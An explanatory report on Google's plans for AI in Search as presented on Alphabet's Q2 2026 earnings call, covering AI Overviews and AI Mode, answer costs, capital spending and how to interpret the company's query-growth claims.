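# Google's plans for AI in Search as described on the Q2 2026 earnings call

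## The earnings call and the search products it was about

On 22 July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, held its second-quarter earnings call, a conference call webcast to the public. Three executives presented the quarter's results and took questions from financial analysts: Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Alphabet and Google; Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, whose responsibilities include advertising; and Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief.

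The discussion of Google Search was mostly about artificial intelligence. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that AI features were leading people to search more and now sent billions of clicks a week to websites. Schindler added that people were asking Search more detailed questions, that Google's AI models had become better at matching ads to those questions, and that Google was testing new kinds of ads inside AI-written answers. Revenue from Search and related properties had grown 17% in a year.

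### How the call worked

Alphabet published its results before the call. In a notice two weeks earlier, Alphabet (2026) had told investors to look on its website for the earnings release, a press statement with the main financial tables. The call began at 4:30pm Eastern time, after the US stock markets had closed. According to the transcript from AllMind (2026), Jim Friedland, head of investor relations, read a legal caution, and then Pichai, Schindler and Ashkenazi gave prepared remarks. Nine analysts, who work for banks and research firms and advise investors on the shares, then asked questions.

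Friedland gave the standard legal caution that some statements "may be considered forward-looking" and that actual results could differ materially. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Alphabet cites near the front of its *Form 10-Q* (2026), generally protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if the company labeled it as a forecast and warned of what could make actual results differ. A speaker may point to a written list of risks instead of reading one aloud, so Friedland referred listeners to the annual and quarterly reports.

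The shield covers only predictions, such as Ashkenazi's statement that Alphabet expected capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. Pichai's statement that Google was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week" is a claim about the present, so the ordinary law against misleading investors governs it. But the claim is imprecise, since it would be true at either two billion or nine billion clicks a week.

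A figure in the quarterly filing, Form 10-Q, is more reliable than a remark on the call. Companies listed in the United States file this report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, after each of the first three quarters. Its accounts follow standard American accounting rules, and the chief executive and finance chief must certify it, though the quarterly numbers are not audited. On the call, Schindler gave the revenue of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, as $95 billion, while the figure in the filing is $94.54 billion.

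The sources differ more in their explanations than in their numbers. In the earnings release, Alphabet (2026) quoted Pichai as saying that "our popular AI features are driving Search query growth". In the filing, the company attributes the rise in Search revenue to more searches, as more people use Google on mobile devices, and to higher spending by advertisers and better ad formats and delivery, without mentioning AI. This omission is weak evidence against Pichai's claim, because Alphabet used almost the same sentence in its reports before it had any AI answers to sell ads on. But without support from the filing, the link between AI and the growth in searches rests on what the executives say.

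Google published an edited version of Pichai's remarks, and several outside companies transcribed the whole call, with small errors. In AllMind's transcript, Pichai introduces a robotaxi called "the Hyundai"; in his published text it is the Ojai. In Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation, Schindler describes more detailed questions "across AI overviews in AI mode". AllMind has "across AI Overviews and AI Mode", which is almost certainly right, because the two are separate products. Pichai's remarks on Search are nearly identical in all three texts.

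Accounting rules determine most of what goes into the filing, but no rule requires Alphabet to publish a running count of searches, AI Mode users or clicks to other websites, so executives choose what to disclose about them and how precisely. Pichai gave a round number for AI Mode's monthly users. He also said that Search usage had hit a record during the football World Cup and that AI Mode responses cost Google less than ever, but he gave no figures for either.

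Alphabet has ordinary commercial reasons for this. Competitors and advertisers follow these calls too, and once a company has given a precise figure, analysts will ask for it again in a quarter when it looks worse. The choice of figures also affects how bad news sounds. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $5.9 billion for the quarter, and Ashkenazi immediately followed it with the figure for the past twelve months, plus $53.3 billion. Because free cash flow isn't defined by standard accounting rules, Alphabet included a table in the release showing how it calculated the number, but it published no such table for the clicks.

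### The two products and the vocabulary

For most of its history Google answered a search with a page of links, some of them ads. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries, with links to web pages, that Google shows above or among those ordinary results. A user does not have to ask for one; Google's systems decide which searches get it. AI Mode is a separate, conversational kind of search, in which AI writes the whole response and the user can ask follow-up questions. Both run on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Their history up to the call is short:

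- May 2024: Google introduces AI Overviews in the United States. Two months later ABC News' *Google's corporate parent still prospering amid shift injecting more AI technology* described "fear and outrage" among online publishers who expected to lose traffic.
- Early 2025: AI Overviews are available in more than 100 countries, according to remarks by Pichai that the search consultant Marie Haynes wrote up at the time.
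- May 2025: Google opens AI Mode to users across the United States.
- July 2025: AI Mode is running in the United States and India, and AI Overviews in more than 200 countries and territories, by the account in Google's *Q2 earnings call*.
- October 2025: Google expands AI Mode globally.
- May 2026: At I/O, its annual developer conference, Google presents AI Overviews and AI Mode as one connected experience.

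By July 2026 the executives often spoke of the two products together. Pichai described "one seamless search experience" and said the billions of weekly clicks came from "AI features in Search". He did not say how many came from AI Overviews, which people see during an ordinary search, and how many from AI Mode.

The word "query" is ambiguous for a related reason. A query is one search entered by a user, which is clear when someone types a few words and gets a page of results. But in AI Mode a user might ask a question and then four follow-ups, and nobody on the call said whether Google counts that as one query or five.

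Monetization means how much ad revenue a given set of searches brings in. Advertisers on Search mostly pay when somebody clicks, so the revenue comes roughly to this:

ad revenue = queries × ad clicks per query × average price of a click

Alphabet's filing has a table headed "Monetization Metrics" that shows the yearly percentage change in paid clicks (engagements with ads on Google's own properties) and in cost-per-click (the average price of one engagement). Paid clicks are the first two terms of the formula multiplied together. Because Alphabet does not report the number of queries, an outsider who sees paid clicks rise cannot tell whether people searched more or clicked on more ads per search. Schindler said he was encouraged by monetization on queries that show AI Overviews, but Alphabet does not report revenue from those queries either.

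Google counts revenue from ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode in a much larger line, "Google Search & other", which came to $63.3 billion in the quarter. This line covers ads on Google Search and on other Google properties such as Gmail, Maps and Play. YouTube ads have their own line. "Google Network", which came to $7.3 billion, covers ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for online advertising, lists AdSense, AdMob and Ad Manager as the services in that line.

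The two revenue lines are very different for website owners. Google gives most of the money from Network ads to the sites and apps that display them. It also makes payments out of Search revenue, but the filing describes the recipients as browser providers, mobile carriers, device makers and software developers, which bring people to Google's search box. The sites in the search results get visitors if people click on their links.

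### What the analysts asked

Investors were focused on matters other than Search. Ortutay (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, took the results as a sign that Alphabet's AI spending was paying off so far. The stock nevertheless dipped, and Kataria (2026), writing for S&P Global in *Alphabet postQ*, connected the fall with the negative free cash flow and the forecast for capital spending, which Ashkenazi had just raised by $15 billion. The questions on the call focused on spending, much of which goes on servers and data centers for AI. In the table, TPUs are tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google designs and has begun selling to other companies.

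| Analyst | Firm | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Nowak | Morgan Stanley | Returns on AI investment; the 2027 spending budget |
| Doug Anmuth | JPMorgan | Whether Gemini can keep up with rival models; coding; debt and equity |
| Eric Sheridan | Goldman Sachs | Demand for TPUs; their share of the cloud order book |
| Ross Sandler | Barclays | Speed of model releases; the market for cheaper models |
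| Michael Nathanson | MoffettNathanson | Google's advantages if all models become equally good; chip margins |
| Mark Shmulik | Bernstein | Rented computing capacity; dividing capacity among Search, model training and cloud |
| Ron Josey | Citi | Monetization of Search and YouTube; the record in searches |
| Ken Gawrelski | Wells Fargo | Returns on computing capacity in 2027; the future of Waymo, the robotaxi company |
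| Ninth analyst (AllMind garbles the name) | | Long-term plans for TPUs; YouTube revenue |

Eight of the nine analysts asked about models, chips, computing capacity or the spending on them. Nathanson, the fifth to ask a question, referred to "the model theme of this call". Josey asked the only direct question about how Search makes money, and he introduced it as a change of topic.

Shmulik mentioned Search in a question, as one of several uses for scarce computing capacity. Pichai replied that the company first sets aside the capacity it needs to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), then allocates capacity to core products such as Search and YouTube and to its cloud customers.

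Josey asked how advertisers were using Google's improved targeting to get better returns, and why searches had reached an all-time high. Schindler addressed only the first question. He named the industries that had contributed most to revenue growth, retail first, and credited Gemini with matching ads to searches more closely. Nobody pressed him to explain the record number of searches, and nobody asked how many clicks websites were getting or whether a search with an AI answer earns as much as one without. Nor did anyone challenge Pichai's claim about clicks during the questions, which are the only part of an earnings call that executives cannot script.

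Those clicks matter a great deal to readers of Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work in search engine optimization, the business of getting web pages to rank well in search results. It began as a personal blog in 2003. Two of its writers wrote about the call. Matt G. Southern, its senior news writer, covered it in *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026) and *Google’s Q2* (2026). Haynes, who owns a consulting firm, discussed it in a column titled *The Future Of Search & AI*.

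## How Google Search produces AI answers and what they cost

On the call, Pichai described a "seamless search experience" that joined AI Overviews and AI Mode. It dated from 19 May 2026, the opening day of I/O, when Robby Stein, a Google Search executive, announced it in a post using almost the same words. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reproduced the post.

Google connected its two AI search products. Someone reading an AI Overview can ask a follow-up question there and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first search. According to Google's announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, this worked worldwide on desktop and mobile from the first day. Google also redesigned the search box. It expands to fit a long question, suggests ways to word it, and accepts images, files, videos and Chrome tabs as well as text.

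The two products remained separate in other ways. They kept their names, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New Search Box Hands Queries To AI Agents, I/O Reveals* reports that in May AI Overviews ran on Gemini 3 by default and AI Mode on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google also promised that people would still get a range of ordinary results. Six months later, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, still described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as "becoming one product", which suggests that the merger was unfinished.

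### From a question to an answer

To take an invented example, suppose someone types: which running shoes suit flat feet and wet pavements and cost less than $120?

On the ordinary results page, Google's systems first decide whether the question gets an AI Overview. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for website owners, says Overviews should help people grasp a complicated subject faster and should appear where they add some benefit. The shoe question, with its several conditions, is a likely candidate, unlike a bank's name typed by someone who only wants the login page. Google can change which searches get Overviews, and Schindler mentioned on the call that they now appear on more commercial searches. AI Mode needs no such decision, since the user has already chosen an AI answer by going there.

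Google then splits the question into several smaller searches and runs them all at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. In *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, the search consultant Aleyda Solis quotes Google's 2025 description of AI Mode as "issuing a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". For the shoes, one search might look for models that support flat feet, another for tests of grip on wet ground, and another for current prices. Running the searches in parallel saves time because the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a company podcast that AI Overviews also use the technique, according to Search Engine Journal.

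Each of the smaller searches returns its own set of pages, and trade sites disagree about where those pages come from. Search Engine Journal concluded from Todorovic's remarks that the AI features run "an entirely separate retrieval layer" on top of the traditional ranking system. The Keyword, a marketing site that summarized Google's guidance, reports that AI Overviews draw on Google's core index, its stored record of the web, and that AI Mode's sub-searches use the same ranking signals as ordinary Search. The Keyword's account, in which largely the same systems handle the additional searches, is safer because it follows Google's documentation, while "entirely separate" is Search Engine Journal's own interpretation.

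Fan-out changes which pages can turn up. A page about grip on wet pavements might never rank for the full shoe question but could rank first for one of its parts. Google warns site owners that publishing a separate page for every sub-search they can guess breaks its spam rules if they do it mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

A Gemini model then writes the answer using the text the searches returned, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval lets the model use information that was not in its training data, such as this week's shoe prices, and lets Google link to the pages the information came from. The method makes invented facts less likely but does not prevent them, because the model can still misread a page or merge two sources that disagree.

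At I/O, Google said that Search would answer questions with tables, graphs and simulations as well as prose. The model would write the code for these on the spot, to suit the particular question. Google planned to offer this free to all users over the summer.

Google shows the finished answer with links to web pages and, where they help, images or videos. It may also include ads. If the user then asks about wide sizes, AI Mode treats the question as part of the same conversation, so the user doesn't need to mention flat feet again. The model has to process more text with every turn, because the earlier questions and answers are included as context.

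### Does Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite write AI Overviews?

The day before the earnings call, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast and cheap model, and some trade sites took this to mean that it would now generate the AI answers. PinMeTo (2026), which sells location-marketing software, told its readers that the model used to generate those answers was changing.

Google's own statement, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), is less specific: "3.5 Flash-Lite is also rolling out in Google Search." Google's announcement gave agentic search, in which software carries out a task for the user, as an example of work that suits the model. Search Engine Roundtable thought AI Overviews and AI Mode were also likely uses, but said this was an assumption.

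Google has confirmed only that Flash-Lite is used somewhere in Search. The model could write AI Overviews, only pass incoming questions to suitable larger models, or only work for Google's new search agents. On the call, Pichai described Flash-Lite as cost-effective and efficient but did not connect it with Search. A model of this kind would make sense for Overviews, which have to appear quickly on a very large number of searches.

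### Agents, personal intelligence and notebooks

Pichai named three things Google was adding to this system, the first of which was agents. An information agent keeps searching after the user has left and sends an update when something relevant changes, such as a new flat coming onto the market. Google planned to give these agents first to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

Personal Intelligence lets users connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, which then draws on their contents in its answers. If a user asks about running shoes, AI Mode might find the receipt for their last pair. Connecting them is optional, and in May Google extended the feature to nearly 200 countries and territories without requiring a subscription. Because of this personalization, two people who type the same words can get different answers. This makes AI Mode harder for outsiders to study, since a researcher's test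 account won't get the same answers as a long-standing Gmail user's.

Pichai did not explain what he meant by notebooks. In NotebookLM, Google's research tool, a notebook is a collection of documents that the user can ask questions about. The closest feature in the I/O announcement is a set of custom dashboards and trackers that users can return to over weeks for long tasks such as planning a wedding. Google did not call those notebooks, so the connection is uncertain.

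### What the user numbers measure

On the July call, Pichai said that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly active users, a milestone Google had already announced in May. His statement therefore doesn't show how much the number of users grew between May and July.

He gave no figure for AI Overviews. A year earlier, in Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), he had said they had more than 2 billion monthly users. The two numbers can't be added to get total users, because many people use both products.

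A monthly active user is normally anyone who uses a product at least once in a month, so someone who uses AI Mode once counts as much as someone who asks it fifty questions a day. Pichai did not define the term on the call. The term is especially loose for AI Overviews, which appear without being requested, so a "user" may be someone who saw one and scrolled past it. Google can also raise the number of users by showing Overviews on more searches.

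A product that a billion people encounter in a month is no longer an experiment, and a small change in how it treats links or ads will affect many websites and businesses. The figures don't show how many people would choose an AI answer over a page of links. They are also hard to compare over time, because a follow-up question under an Overview now leads into AI Mode. Some of the people Google counts as AI Mode users from May onward may not know that they have switched products.

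### What an answer costs

In April, Pichai said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In July, he said the cost of AI Mode responses had reached its lowest level since launch. He credited hardware and engineering both times.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes some computing. The cost of an answer comes roughly to this:

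cost of an answer = tokens read × cost per token read + tokens written × cost per token written + cost of the searches

Fan-out mostly increases the first term, because each sub-search adds text for the model to process. Long conversations increase it too. The second term grows when the answer is longer or includes working code, and when the model reasons at length before replying, since that hidden reasoning also consists of tokens.

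Google's public prices give a rough idea of how an answer's cost divides between reading and writing. PinMeTo lists Flash-Lite at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of web pages and writes 600, the reading costs 0.3 cents and the writing 0.15 cents, for a total of 0.45 cents. If fan-out triples the text to read, the total rises to 1.05 cents. These token counts are hypothetical, and the totals leave out the searches. Google may also use a model other than Flash-Lite for these answers, and its own cost may be quite different from the prices it charges outside developers.

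Google can lower the cost in several ways. It can use a smaller model, or one that produces fewer words. PPC Land (2026) reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came out in the same week as the call, uses 17% fewer output tokens. Google can also run the model on better chips. In April Pichai said that the new TPU 8i, a chip designed for running models rather than training them, delivered 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. Google can also store the answer to a common question and show it again. Pichai did not say how much of the saving came from any of these.

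Neither of his claims can be converted into a dollar amount. A 30% cut could lower the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.7 cents or from 10 cents to 7, and "lowest since launch" could mean slightly below the previous low or far below it. The cut claimed in April is also measured from the upgrade to Gemini 3. If the new model initially cost much more to run than the old one, Google could have cut that cost by 30% and still been paying more per answer than before the upgrade.

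The July claim rules that out for AI Mode, because its baseline is the product's launch in 2025, before Gemini 3 existed. It is therefore the more informative of the two claims, even without a percentage. It does not cover AI Overviews, which appear on ordinary searches and reached about twice as many people as AI Mode, according to Pichai's latest figures. He also did not say whether the cost of an "AI Mode response" includes newer features such as agents that run around the clock.

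Google's total spending on AI answers can rise even as the cost of each answer falls. In May Google said that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. If the number of answers doubles while each one costs 30% less, total spending rises by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). This figure is only an illustration, because the growth rate and the cost cut apply to different periods and slightly different products. But it explains how Google could report record efficiency in Search while telling investors that it was short of computing capacity.

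### Who gets the computing power

Alphabet could not meet demand for its chips in July. Ashkenazi said this had been true for several quarters and that the company would rent more capacity from other firms as a stopgap, which would somewhat reduce its cloud profit margin.

Search has a strong claim on Google's available resources, but Pichai put developing artificial general intelligence ahead of it in his answer to Shmulik. He didn't rank Search above Cloud or give percentages. Shmulik also asked whether the way Google divides those resources had changed, and Pichai didn't say.

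His order of priorities hurts Search less than it may seem to, because the first share of capacity goes to developing the Gemini models that Search runs on. In the short run, though, a chip that is answering Search questions can't also train Gemini 4 or serve a paying cloud customer. Google therefore has a reason to reduce the computing that AI answers need, even if Search can easily afford them, because it can use or sell the saved capacity elsewhere.

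### Capital spending and free cash flow

The long-term remedy for the shortage is to build more capacity. Alphabet's capital spending in the second quarter was $44.9 billion, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure for AI. About 60% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Ashkenazi raised the 2026 capital spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than planned.

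Operations brought in only $39.1 billion in the second quarter, so free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion (the rounded figures give minus $5.8 billion). Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported free cash flow of $10.1 billion for the first quarter.

A company can be very profitable and still have negative free cash flow. When Alphabet buys a server, it pays right away, but accounting rules spread the expense, called depreciation, over the years the server is in use. Alphabet's operating profit for the second quarter was $40.8 billion, with most of the quarter's capital spending still to be deducted. Ashkenazi warned that higher depreciation would keep weighing on profits.

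Alphabet's third-quarter results, published on 28 October, showed capital spending of $51.4 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
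| Third quarter | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Capital spending accounts for most of the change during the year, but cash from operations in the third quarter was also 13% lower than a year before, even though operating profit rose 30%. One reason was inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Rijo notes that Alphabet did not explain the increase in its earnings release. Ashkenazi had offered a likely explanation in July, when she said that Alphabet builds TPU systems before selling them to other companies. If that is the cause, part of the cash shortfall comes from a business that has little to do with Search.

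Alphabet covered the gap with outside money, raising $28.7 billion during the third quarter by issuing notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. It bought back no stock. Cash from operations still covered about 82% of the quarter's capital spending, so the analyst Luke Lango overstated the case when he said Alphabet was now paying for its AI expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

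In October, Alphabet confirmed its spending forecast for the year. It had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months. Gerut reports expected spending of $300 billion for 2027. Some of this spending is already hard to cancel. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) found $1.08 trillion of commitments in the quarterly filing, some of which run past 2031.

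These numbers don't show how much of the spending is for Search. Alphabet uses the same data centers to train Gemini, serve cloud customers and answer searches, and Ashkenazi did not divide the total among these uses on the July call. The division that contains Search and YouTube made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter, about $12 billion less than Alphabet's capital spending.

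## What Google said about the number and length of searches

On the July call, Pichai said AI features were "driving growth in queries" and that AI Mode, like AI Overviews before it, was bringing "an incremental increase in Search queries overall". Search usage had also reached an all-time high during the World Cup. Schindler added that people using the two AI products were asking "more specific and detailed questions".

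AllMind's transcript of the call contains no search count, growth rate or average search length. In March 2025, Google said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. A 1% increase on that total would be more than 50 billion searches, so the growth Pichai described could be a large number of searches but a small percentage.

The World Cup record is weak evidence about AI's effect on Search. Pichai offered it as a sign of how much people turn to Google in important moments. After the World Cup final in December 2022, 17 months before Google introduced AI Overviews, he announced that Search had just seen its highest traffic ever. Records are also common for a growing product. Pichai reported record usage on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) in February and record queries on the next call in April.

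Schindler also said in July that AI Max, the setting that matches ads to searches beyond an advertiser's chosen keywords, was unlocking "billions of net new searches". He had made a similar statement on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), explaining that the tool matches advertisers with queries "they weren't reaching before". The searches are new to the advertisers, but people may have been typing them for years. In April he gave the example of the online marketplace Etsy, which got 10% more search volume with AI Max; 15% of those queries were new to its business.

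### The claims from July 2025 to October 2026

Google made similar claims on each of its quarterly calls from July 2025 to October 2026. For the October 2026 call, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported what Pichai said, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) quoted Schindler.

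| Date of call | Claim | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Overviews are driving "over 10% more queries" | Worldwide, but only the types of query that show Overviews | Google |
| July 2025 | Overall and commercial queries grew over the year | All searches; no rate | Google |
| October 2025 | Yearly query growth sped up, "largely driven by our AI investments" | All searches; no rate | Alphabet |
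| October 2025 | AI Mode queries doubled over the quarter | AI Mode in the United States | Alphabet |
| February 2026 | More usage than in any earlier quarter | All of Search; no total | Alphabet |
| February 2026 | Daily AI Mode queries per user have doubled since launch | AI Mode in the United States | Alphabet |
| February 2026 | Queries are three times as long as traditional searches; nearly one in six uses voice or images | AI Mode | Alphabet |
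| April 2026 | Queries are "at an all time high" | All searches; no total | Alphabet |
| July 2026 | AI Mode brings an "incremental increase" in queries | All searches; no amount | Pichai |
| October 2026 | Fastest yearly growth in queries for five years | All searches; no rate | Xinhua |
| October 2026 | "The majority of AI Mode queries are incremental" | AI Mode; no exact share | TechSpot |
| October 2026 | Queries are about three times as long as traditional ones; one in five uses voice, images or documents | AI Mode | Kanchwala |

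Google gave figures for its AI products, but for Search as a whole it said only which way a measure was moving or that it had set a record. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, pointed out that in October Pichai also left out the growth rate and the total number of queries, and that Alphabet didn't say how much of the growth came from each AI feature.

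The 10% figure from July 2025 is the most specific claim about growth, but it covers only some types of search. How much AI Overviews added to the total number of searches depends on how common those types are. A 10% increase in them would add 2% to the total if they made up a fifth of searches, and 5% if they made up half. Pichai did not give their share, but he said the effect was still increasing, and in October 2025 he said it had become stronger, especially among younger people.

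Google made its strongest claim about the total number of searches in October 2026, when it said the total was growing at its fastest rate in five years. That normally means growth was at least as fast in about 2021, when Google had no AI-written answers, so it had apparently reached a similar rate without them. Still, the growth rate rose in late 2025, when AI Mode was spreading, and was at a five-year high a year later, which fits Pichai's explanation.

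### What "incremental" means

A search is incremental if the user would not have made it without the feature. To know how many searches AI Mode has added, Google therefore has to compare how much people search with how much the same people would have searched without AI Mode. A year-over-year rise in searches doesn't provide that comparison, and neither does the number of AI Mode queries, since some of them replace ordinary searches.

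Companies usually estimate such an effect with a holdout experiment. Google would hide AI Mode from a random sample of users, perhaps 1%, for several months and compare their total searches with everyone else's. The sample has to be random because people who choose AI Mode probably already search more than most, so comparing them with people who ignore it would exaggerate the effect. For the same reason, the group with access must include people who never open AI Mode. The experiment has to run for months because, as Pichai said in July 2025, people search more as they learn what the AI features can do, and that learning takes time.

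The 10% figure for AI Overviews looks like the result of such an experiment, but Pichai gave no baseline, sample or duration with it, and he did not mention a holdout test in his prepared remarks from July 2025 to July 2026. Even a good experiment could mislead if it covered only the types of query that show Overviews. Someone who used to type "flat feet shoes" might learn to type a full question instead. If only the full question brings up an Overview, the experiment would count an extra search even though the total had not changed.

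The number of queries can also rise because people take more steps to do the same things. Suppose users have 100 tasks, each of which takes one ordinary search. They then move 20 of the tasks to AI Mode and take an average of 2.5 turns on each, counting the first question as a turn. Those 20 tasks now produce 50 queries and the other 80 still produce 80, so the total rises from 100 to 130 even though the tasks haven't changed.

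Now imagine that the group moves nothing to AI Mode but uses it for 12 extra tasks, things they would never have looked up otherwise, again at 2.5 turns each. The total is the same. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Tasks | Ordinary searches | AI Mode queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 tasks move to AI Mode | 100 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| AI Mode leads to 12 new tasks | 112 | 100 | 30 | 130 |

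In both cases AI Mode has caused a 30% increase in queries, so a holdout experiment that counted only queries could not distinguish between them. The difference matters a lot to Google's business because each new task is another occasion when somebody might want to buy something, while extra turns on an old task mostly prolong an occasion Google already had.

Schindler's statement in October that most AI Mode queries are incremental would be true in both cases as well. When 20 tasks move, 50 AI Mode queries replace 20 ordinary searches, so 30 of the 50, or 60%, are incremental. In general, where AI Mode only takes over existing tasks:

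incremental share = 1 − (ordinary searches replaced ÷ AI Mode queries)

The share passes one half as soon as people take more than two turns in AI Mode for every ordinary search they give up.

Schindler's claim is still informative, because AI Mode could have reduced the number of searches. People reword many ordinary searches because the first attempt fails. If each of the 20 tasks had needed three ordinary searches, the move to AI Mode would have cut the total from 60 queries to 50. According to Schindler, that is not the usual pattern. His statement also implies that a minority of AI Mode queries, possibly a large one, replaced ordinary searches.

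People sometimes search more because a product has got worse. In 2012 Microsoft researchers described a bug in Bing, the company's search engine, that had made the results much worse. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to try again. The researchers recommended looking at how often people come back, since a user who gets good answers returns with new questions. That bears more directly on whether AI answers are useful than the number of searches does. Pichai said in October 2025 and again in April 2026 that people were coming back to Search more, but he gave no figure.

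### Whether a follow-up counts as a query

When 20 tasks move to AI Mode, follow-up questions account for the whole increase. If Google counted each conversation as one query, those tasks would produce 20 queries and the total would stay at 100.

Google counts a follow-up in AI Mode as a new query in Search Console, the tool that shows website owners how their pages perform in Search. According to the tool's help pages, Google attributes the links and clicks in the new response to that new query. This rule covers only Search Console reports. One can infer that Google probably uses the same definition for investors, since follow-ups are real requests that it has to process and answer, and a second definition would serve little purpose.

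In February, Alphabet told investors that "a significant portion" of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question. The third quarter, from July to September, was the first full quarter in which people could ask a follow-up directly under an AI Overview. It was also the quarter in which Pichai reported the fastest query growth in five years. Some of that growth may therefore come from people who now split one question into several queries.

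Automated searches raise a similar problem. The sub-searches that Google runs to prepare an AI answer are not ordinary queries, because no user enters them, and Pichai's remarks about people searching more suggest that he leaves them out. Information agents are harder to classify because a single request may set off hundreds of searches over the following month. The executives did not explain in July how Google counts these searches.

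### Other reasons for the growth

Pichai attributes much of the increase to AI features. Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying in October, "Our AI investments are driving overall Search query growth, including commercial queries". Google was changing several other things over the same period, so a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effects of AI features from those of the other changes.

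In July, Ashkenazi said that sales and marketing expenses had risen 18% from a year earlier, partly because Alphabet was spending more to support the Gemini app and Search. They had risen 23% in the first quarter, mainly for the same reason. If that spending worked, it brought people to Search who would otherwise have gone elsewhere or not searched at all.

Search has also become faster, and people tend to use a quick service more. In April, Alphabet reported that Google had cut the delay before results appear by more than 35% over five years. Mobile use has grown too, according to the company's quarterly filing. None of these developments is new enough to be an obvious cause of a sudden acceleration, so AI plausibly explains at least part of it. A holdout experiment, which withholds the AI features from some users, would show how much, because marketing, speed and mobile use would affect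 both groups equally.

In February, Google said that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. That is impressive, because such averages often fall as a product spreads from its most enthusiastic users to more casual ones. But the figure covers only AI Mode, so it doesn't show whether people search more overall. Someone who moves five searches a day from the ordinary results page to AI Mode makes five more AI Mode queries without searching more in total.

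### Longer questions and questions without words

In July, Schindler did not say how much more detailed people's questions had become. The only figure for length that Google gave investors between February and October was that AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional searches. This ratio does not show how many words either type contained. It was about the same at the start and end of that period, although Google had redesigned its search box in between to suit long questions.

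The ratio compares two products rather than the same people over time. Users who have a complicated question are more likely to take it to AI Mode. AI Mode queries would be longer for that reason even if nobody had changed how they write. The effect on the average search also depends on how much people use AI Mode. Suppose it handled a tenth of all searches and the rest stayed the same length:

average length = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

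The average search would then be 20% longer, which is a noticeable change but much smaller than "three times as long" suggests.

Google did not say whether its average length includes short follow-ups such as "in wide sizes?" If it does, opening questions must average more than three times the length of a traditional search. Question length matters for advertising because Google used to find long searches hard to match with ads.

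In February, nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. By October, according to Kanchwala, one in five used voice, images or documents. Part of this increase of more than three percentage points may come from the wider category, since the earlier figure didn't mention documents and Google began accepting files in its main search box in May.

Kanchwala also reports that Google now handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month, a rare absolute number that covers far more than AI Mode. That is 600 billion a year, or about 12% of the annual total Google gave in March 2025. It is unclear whether that total included visual searches. If it did, they now make up a substantial share of all searches, and query length has no obvious meaning for them.

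### Evidence from outside Google

Research firms estimate search activity from panels, groups of people who let software record what they do online. A panel can measure fairly well how often its members search in a web browser, but it is less reliable for total searches because the firm has to scale up from its members to everyone who uses Google. Browser software also misses searches made in phone apps, by voice or with a camera, and it may miss AI Mode follow-ups if it counts only new results pages. Google says much of its growth is in these newer kinds of search. A panel could therefore record fewer searches per person while Google's own total went up.

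Apple has direct data on searches made in its Safari browser. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that these searches had fallen in April for the first time. He linked the fall to people using AI instead. Google replied the same day that its overall queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

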